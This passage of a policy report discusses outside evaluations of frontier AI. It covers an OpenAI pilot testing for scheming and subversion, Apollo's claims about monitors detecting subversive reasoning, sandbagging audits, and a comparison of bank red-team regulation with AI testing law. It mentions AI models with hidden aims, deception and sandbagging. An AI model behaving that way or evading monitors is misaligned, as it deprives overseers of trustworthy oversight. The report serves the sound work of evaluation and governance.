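A day later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that, in Apollo's view, a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it, no model attempted it during internal use, and the monitoring would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

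OpenAI's pilot follows this design closely, and Apollo will test versions of all four claims. However, Apollo's essay requires that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while the pilot tests whether it would be "detectable", and this difference could matter. Reasoning that a good monitor would catch could still go undetected if the company doesn't have such a monitor watching all of it. In one Pentagon weapon test, an alarm made an attack detectable, but operators ignored it because it was always red.

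The pilot is fairly well resourced. Six people each working 160 hours a month for four months would put in about 3,840 hours. The auditors in the sandbagging game had 240 hours, and outside evaluators have often had only days. OpenAI also provides computing power and researchers who can explain the material.

Access is the main problem. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying that OpenAI had limited the work to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said the terms fell short of what it would call a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale's researchers thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

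A narrow evaluation is better at finding problems than at showing there are none. If Apollo finds that one part of training rewards subversion, it has disproved the claim that no part does. If it finds nothing, the rest of the training remains unexamined. Suppose training had ten parts, each with an independent 5% chance of rewarding subversion. The chance that at least one did so would be about 40%, and ruling out one part would lower it only to about 37%.

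The public terms give little indication of how much the findings will influence OpenAI's decisions. Apollo's reports could affect how OpenAI trains later models, and its work during the four months might influence decisions sooner. But Transluce's terms, the most detailed of the four public descriptions, do not require OpenAI to wait for its results before making any release or training decision. Under those terms, a six-week review that starts in early December could finish before a major decision or well after it.

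OpenAI replied to the criticism that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. This is a fair reason to start small, but a less convincing explanation for falling short of what Altman said, because OpenAI already knows what access its employees have. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, former OpenAI safety researchers consider the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

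By agreeing to take part, Apollo and Transluce lend OpenAI some of their credibility. A reader who knows only that four respected organisations work inside the company may assume more scrutiny than there is. Apollo and Transluce can partly correct this because they have the right to describe the limits, and both did so before publishing any results. If they had refused to take part, the public would not have the reports or know what OpenAI was unwilling to show.

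## Tests that regulators require: banks and AI developers

European Union law requires the largest banks to hire people to attack their live systems at least once every three years, and a public authority follows each test from start to finish. AI developers have looser duties. The EU requires the makers of the most capable models to run test attacks on them but leaves most of the details open. California and New York mainly require companies to publish what they do.

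### One bank's test, from letter to attestation

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires "threat-led penetration testing", in which the red team copies the methods of criminals or states that might attack the bank. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which follow TIBER-EU, a framework that the European Central Bank (ECB) first published in 2018. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains how to apply the framework to the large banks that the ECB supervises directly.

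The ECB selects the banks that matter most to the financial system, but can leave one out if its size and risks don't justify a test. It sends each chosen bank a letter and appoints a test manager and at least one alternate. The Commission encourages authorities to keep these managers out of the bank's ordinary supervision during the test, partly so the bank treats the test as a chance to learn.

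The bank then forms a small control team, whose members must be senior enough to have access to the board. Only the control team, the board, the hired specialists and the authorities know about the test, and they refer to it by a code name. The bank has six months from the letter to propose which of its critical functions the testers will attack. Its board and the authority must both approve the choice, which makes it harder for the bank to leave out a system it knows is weak.

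Next, a threat intelligence firm spends about four weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for stolen passwords, vulnerable software and revealing posts by employees, and works out who might attack the bank and why. The control team chooses at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) requires the scenarios to include an attack that disrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. At most one scenario may involve an imagined future threat.

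The attack lasts at least 12 weeks. The testers try to reach "flags", objectives in the bank's systems that were agreed in advance. They may trick employees into revealing passwords or, with the bank's formal consent, enter a building to plant a device, but they may not bribe, blackmail or threaten anyone. Because nobody has warned the defenders, the test shows how quickly they notice an intruder and how they respond.

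The control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as a login or a description of the internal network, but it should not hand over the flag or switch off security controls. The ECB justifies leg-ups on the grounds that real attackers may have months to prepare and need not obey the law. Suppose an attack has five stages, and the testers have a 60% chance of getting through each one in the time available. Without help they would reach the fifth stage only 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and the bank would usually learn nothing about its innermost defences. The control team logs each leg-up, so readers of the final report can see where the testers needed help.

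After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what has happened. The testers submit a report within four weeks, and the defenders write their own account of what they saw. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides replay it together step by step and explore attacks that the testers had no time to try. The Pentagon's cyber red teams sometimes had much less contact with defenders, and one left without writing a report.

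Once the authority has accepted both reports, the bank has eight weeks to produce a remediation plan. For each finding, the plan must give the root cause, the proposed repair, its priority, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of doing nothing. The bank's regular supervisors assess the plan and follow up on it.

Finally, the ECB issues an attestation, which certifies that the bank carried out the test properly. The test has no pass mark, and the attestation does not mean the bank is secure. If the bank breaks the rules, for instance by letting the defenders find out in advance, the ECB can refuse the attestation or require another test.

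The regulation does not require testers to attack the repaired systems again, and the next compulsory test may be three years away. The replay does not fill this gap, because it takes place before the bank has finished its plan.

### Who may do the testing

An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments, and their firm must carry insurance and supply five references. The threat intelligence firm must always come from outside the bank, and its staff may not work on the bank's defences at the same time. The bank chooses and pays these firms, but cannot sign a contract if the authority thinks they don't meet the requirements. In exceptional circumstances, the bank can hire people who don't meet some of the requirements, provided it takes steps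 to reduce the resulting risk.

These rules would have excluded some of the AI red teams that Ren and colleagues heard about, such as a team of four part-time interns.

Some financial institutions may use their own employees as testers if the authority approves. An in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the institution or its group for the past year. The institution must have a policy for judging the team's competence and conflicts of interest, and must hire outside testers for every third test. A team that mixes employees and outsiders counts as in-house. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must use outside testers every time.

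### What British tests keep finding

The EU's rules are too new to have much of a record. Britain's equivalent, CBEST, dates from 2014. The Bank of England and two other regulators publish a summary of its findings each year.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which the regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Red teams exploited unpatched systems, weak passwords, and passwords that staff had saved in spreadsheets or shared folders. Some helpdesks barely checked callers' identities, and some monitoring systems were too poorly tuned to detect the early stages of an attack. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* points out that the firms already had access to public data on known software flaws.

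The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) describes much the same weaknesses, including shared administrator accounts and passwords stored as plain text. The *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) calls weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue". It also gives encouraging examples, such as security staff who removed the attackers before they could affect an important service.

In 2025 the tested firms also rated their own handling of threat intelligence, and their scores beat their targets in every area. These scores are consistent with the red teams' results, because a firm can know a lot about its attackers and still fail to keep them out. But a regulator who had seen only the self-assessment would have had a much more favorable view of the firms.

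It is hard to tell whether banks are improving. The 2023 and 2024 reports give no totals to compare with the 469 tactics, and each year's report covers a different round of tests. A list of weaknesses can also stay the same while firms get better. Suppose 30% of firms store passwords insecurely, and a regulator tests 13 firms and lists every weakness found in at least one. Insecure passwords would appear on the list 99% of the time (1 − 0.7¹³). If the share of firms with insecure passwords fell to 15%, the weakness would still appear 88% of the time (1 − 0.85¹³). Regulators could show a trend by publishing how long defenders took to notice the attack, how many leg-ups the testers needed, and how many weaknesses from a firm's previous test could still be exploited.

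The latest report warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, and advises firms to check that each fix works in practice. The Bank of England wants firms to hire a different testing company each time, and will question those that don't. A new company brings different methods and is less likely than a long-standing one to soften its findings to keep the client.

### What AI law requires

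The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant to cover the most capable models. They must evaluate these models, which includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing. They must also assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act sets no minimum length for the tests and does not require outsiders to carry them out. These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

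The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or can restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. No voluntary testing scheme has comparable powers. But unlike the ECB with banks, the Commission does not approve each test plan or follow each attack.

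A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign it commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* cites the Code as a sign that regulators now recognise the value of outside assessment. Evaluators are supposed to receive "appropriate" access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice. It could mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

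California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could apparently comply by saying that it used no outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

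New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and will require developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state is setting up an oversight office inside its financial regulator.

| | Large EU bank | AI developer in the EU | AI developer in California or New York |
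|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone attack the system? | Yes, at least every three years | Yes, with no fixed length or interval | No explicit duty |
| Must outsiders do it? | Yes | Not under the Act, but usually under the voluntary Code | No |
| Who can inspect the results? | The ECB and the bank's supervisors | The AI Office | The public sees summaries, and state agencies receive incident reports |
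| Who can order a fix? | The bank's supervisors | The Commission | Neither law seems to give an agency this power |

The EU therefore has strong powers over AI developers but few detailed rules for testing. The two American states have neither, although outsiders can judge a company against the framework it publishes.

### Proposals for access and assurance

Several groups have tried to supply the missing detail. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. According to *Expanding External Access*, it requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". The access required therefore depends on what is being evaluated, so evaluators looking for hidden aims should get more than those checking whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. But a company and its evaluators could easily disagree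 about how much access is sufficient.

*Expanding External Access* instead proposes three levels, each combining access to the model with information about it:

- AL1 gives evaluators black-box access and minimal information. It might suit a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.
- AL2 adds substantial information and limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
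- AL3 gives white-box access and comprehensive information. It might suit a dramatic advance in capability, or a case where the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

The proposal matches these levels to the Code's three meanings of "appropriate", though this matching is its own interpretation. It treats time separately, and notes that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A bank's red team gets at least 12 weeks.

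The levels would give companies and evaluators a common vocabulary, but someone has to choose the level before the evaluation starts. A company that wrongly believed its new model was a minor update would choose AL1, the level least likely to reveal the mistake. Evaluators would need the right to move to a higher level if early results surprised them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes levels, but its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit provides. At the lower levels, auditors can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher ones, they assess the company as a whole, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. At AAL-2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors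 see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. According to the paper, AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

These levels would help a reader who sees only a short public summary of an audit. They also discourage auditors from claiming too much, since an auditor working at AAL-1 would have to admit to taking much on trust. Employees of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce contributed to the paper, and their organisations would gain work if regulators adopted the levels. That is a reason to check the details, though such a scheme would be hard to design without people who carry out audits.

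The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of frontier model developers, is more cautious about outside assessments. It thinks they are useful "where appropriate" but should not replace a company's own testing. Outsiders might confirm the company's results, test its claims with different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. For example, they could reveal mistakes in the original work by repeating a test in which a model came out just below a danger threshold.

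Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, developers decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. The Forum says that few organisations can do rigorous assessments and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Both are reasons to introduce requirements gradually, but they are weaker reasons to wait until the field has matured, because requirements also create demand for qualified testers. European regulators had nearly seven years' experience of TIBER-EU tests before DORA made such testing compulsory. AI regulators may have to move faster, but they could also try out detailed rules under the Code before writing them into law.

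The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights nonprofit, supports outside assessment but worries about how policymakers will design it. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks and "do more to protect AI companies than people". An assessment might produce a certificate that a company could cite to critics or a court after something went wrong.

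This concern applies to a proposal from the advocacy group Fathom. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government would set safety standards, licensed private organisations would check AI systems against them, and companies would choose whether to take part. Those that took part would gain a mark of trust and "legal clarity". That could be a fair exchange if the standards were strict, but if they were weak, companies would get legal benefits in return for very little, and the ones most in need of checking could stay out.

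### How far the comparison with banks holds

A bank's red team knows it has succeeded when it reaches a flag. Some AI tests can work the same way. For example, testers have beaten a released product's safeguards if they get it to give complete instructions for a dangerous task. A flag is much harder to define when testers are searching for a model's hidden aims, because two careful evaluators may read the same transcript and disagree about whether the model was deceptive. This difficulty seems more important than the lack of a pass mark, since bank tests don't have one either.

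Threat intelligence is also easier to gather for banks. The British report can describe real criminals, such as Scattered Spider, a group that tricks helpdesk staff into resetting passwords. AI testers can study people who misuse chatbots, but they have few real cases of anyone using AI to cause a catastrophe. The bank rules allow only one speculative scenario per test, whereas most scenarios in an AI test might have to be speculative.

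Banks also change more slowly than AI developers. A single bank test can take about 62 weeks, counting the six months allowed for choosing the scope and the usual or minimum times for the later stages. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November. A test every three years would miss many generations of models, and even a yearly test would miss several. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that audit findings should expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh review. This approach would suit AI better than testing at fixed intervals.

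A bank's supervisors stay in place from one test to the next and can see whether the bank kept its promises. By contrast, the Commission had held its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI for only four months by December 2026, and the American testing centre has had trouble keeping a director. Banks also have more to lose from their own weaknesses than AI developers do, because a successful attacker may take their money. Much of the harm from a misused AI model would fall on people unconnected to the developer, so a regulator has less reason to assume the developer will make expensive repairs willingly.

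The secrecy of the bank tests would transfer well to AI. When government testers attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, the company knew about the work and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This helped the testers find weaknesses, but the exercise could not show whether OpenAI would have noticed and stopped a real attacker. In a test on the bank model, every defence would stay on and only a small control team would know about the test, so the company's monitoring staff would have to detect the attack on their own. Hiding the test from the AI model itself would be harder.

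### When a compulsory test becomes a formality

New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI tools used in hiring. According to CDT, the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Employers could comply with such a law and carry on as before, which is close to ritual testing.

The rules for banks carry a similar risk. A bank can complete 12 weeks of testing, using three scenarios and a team with the right references, without becoming any more secure. Because the attestation covers only the procedure, a manager who wanted only the attestation could propose a remediation plan of modest repairs with distant completion dates. The main check on this is the supervisor, who sees the findings and can object.

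Detailed rules prevent the lowest-effort token tests, such as those that last three days or use beginners as testers. Making tests mandatory also prevents some problems with voluntary testing, where a company can stop inviting testers after an embarrassing report, and a careful company can lose ground to a rival that skips the test.

Deciding what should happen after a bad result is harder. CDT (2025) noted that assessing a system against defined standards can trigger required repairs or determine whether a product may enter the market. The ECB instead treats its test mainly as a learning exercise. A bank that cannot fail the test has less reason to hide its weaknesses, but under the same rule an AI company could release a dangerous model with only a plan to fix it later.

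If a bad result can block a release, companies have a reason to look for lenient testers. Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw, and a company can choose between two qualified firms, one that finds 90% of such flaws and one that finds 40%. If any serious finding delays the launch, the chance of a delay is 27% with the better firm and 12% with the weaker one. A company that cared mainly about its schedule would hire the weaker firm. Minimum qualifications would not prevent this, because both firms meet them. To counter it, a regulator could assign the testers itself or judge each firm by how many planted flaws it finds.

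*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies. Tech Policy Press points out that many assessors are small and risk depending on payments from the companies they test. Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding, according to Fathom. An assessor paid from a pool would not lose its income for reporting a serious flaw, though it might still need the developer's cooperation to examine the next model.
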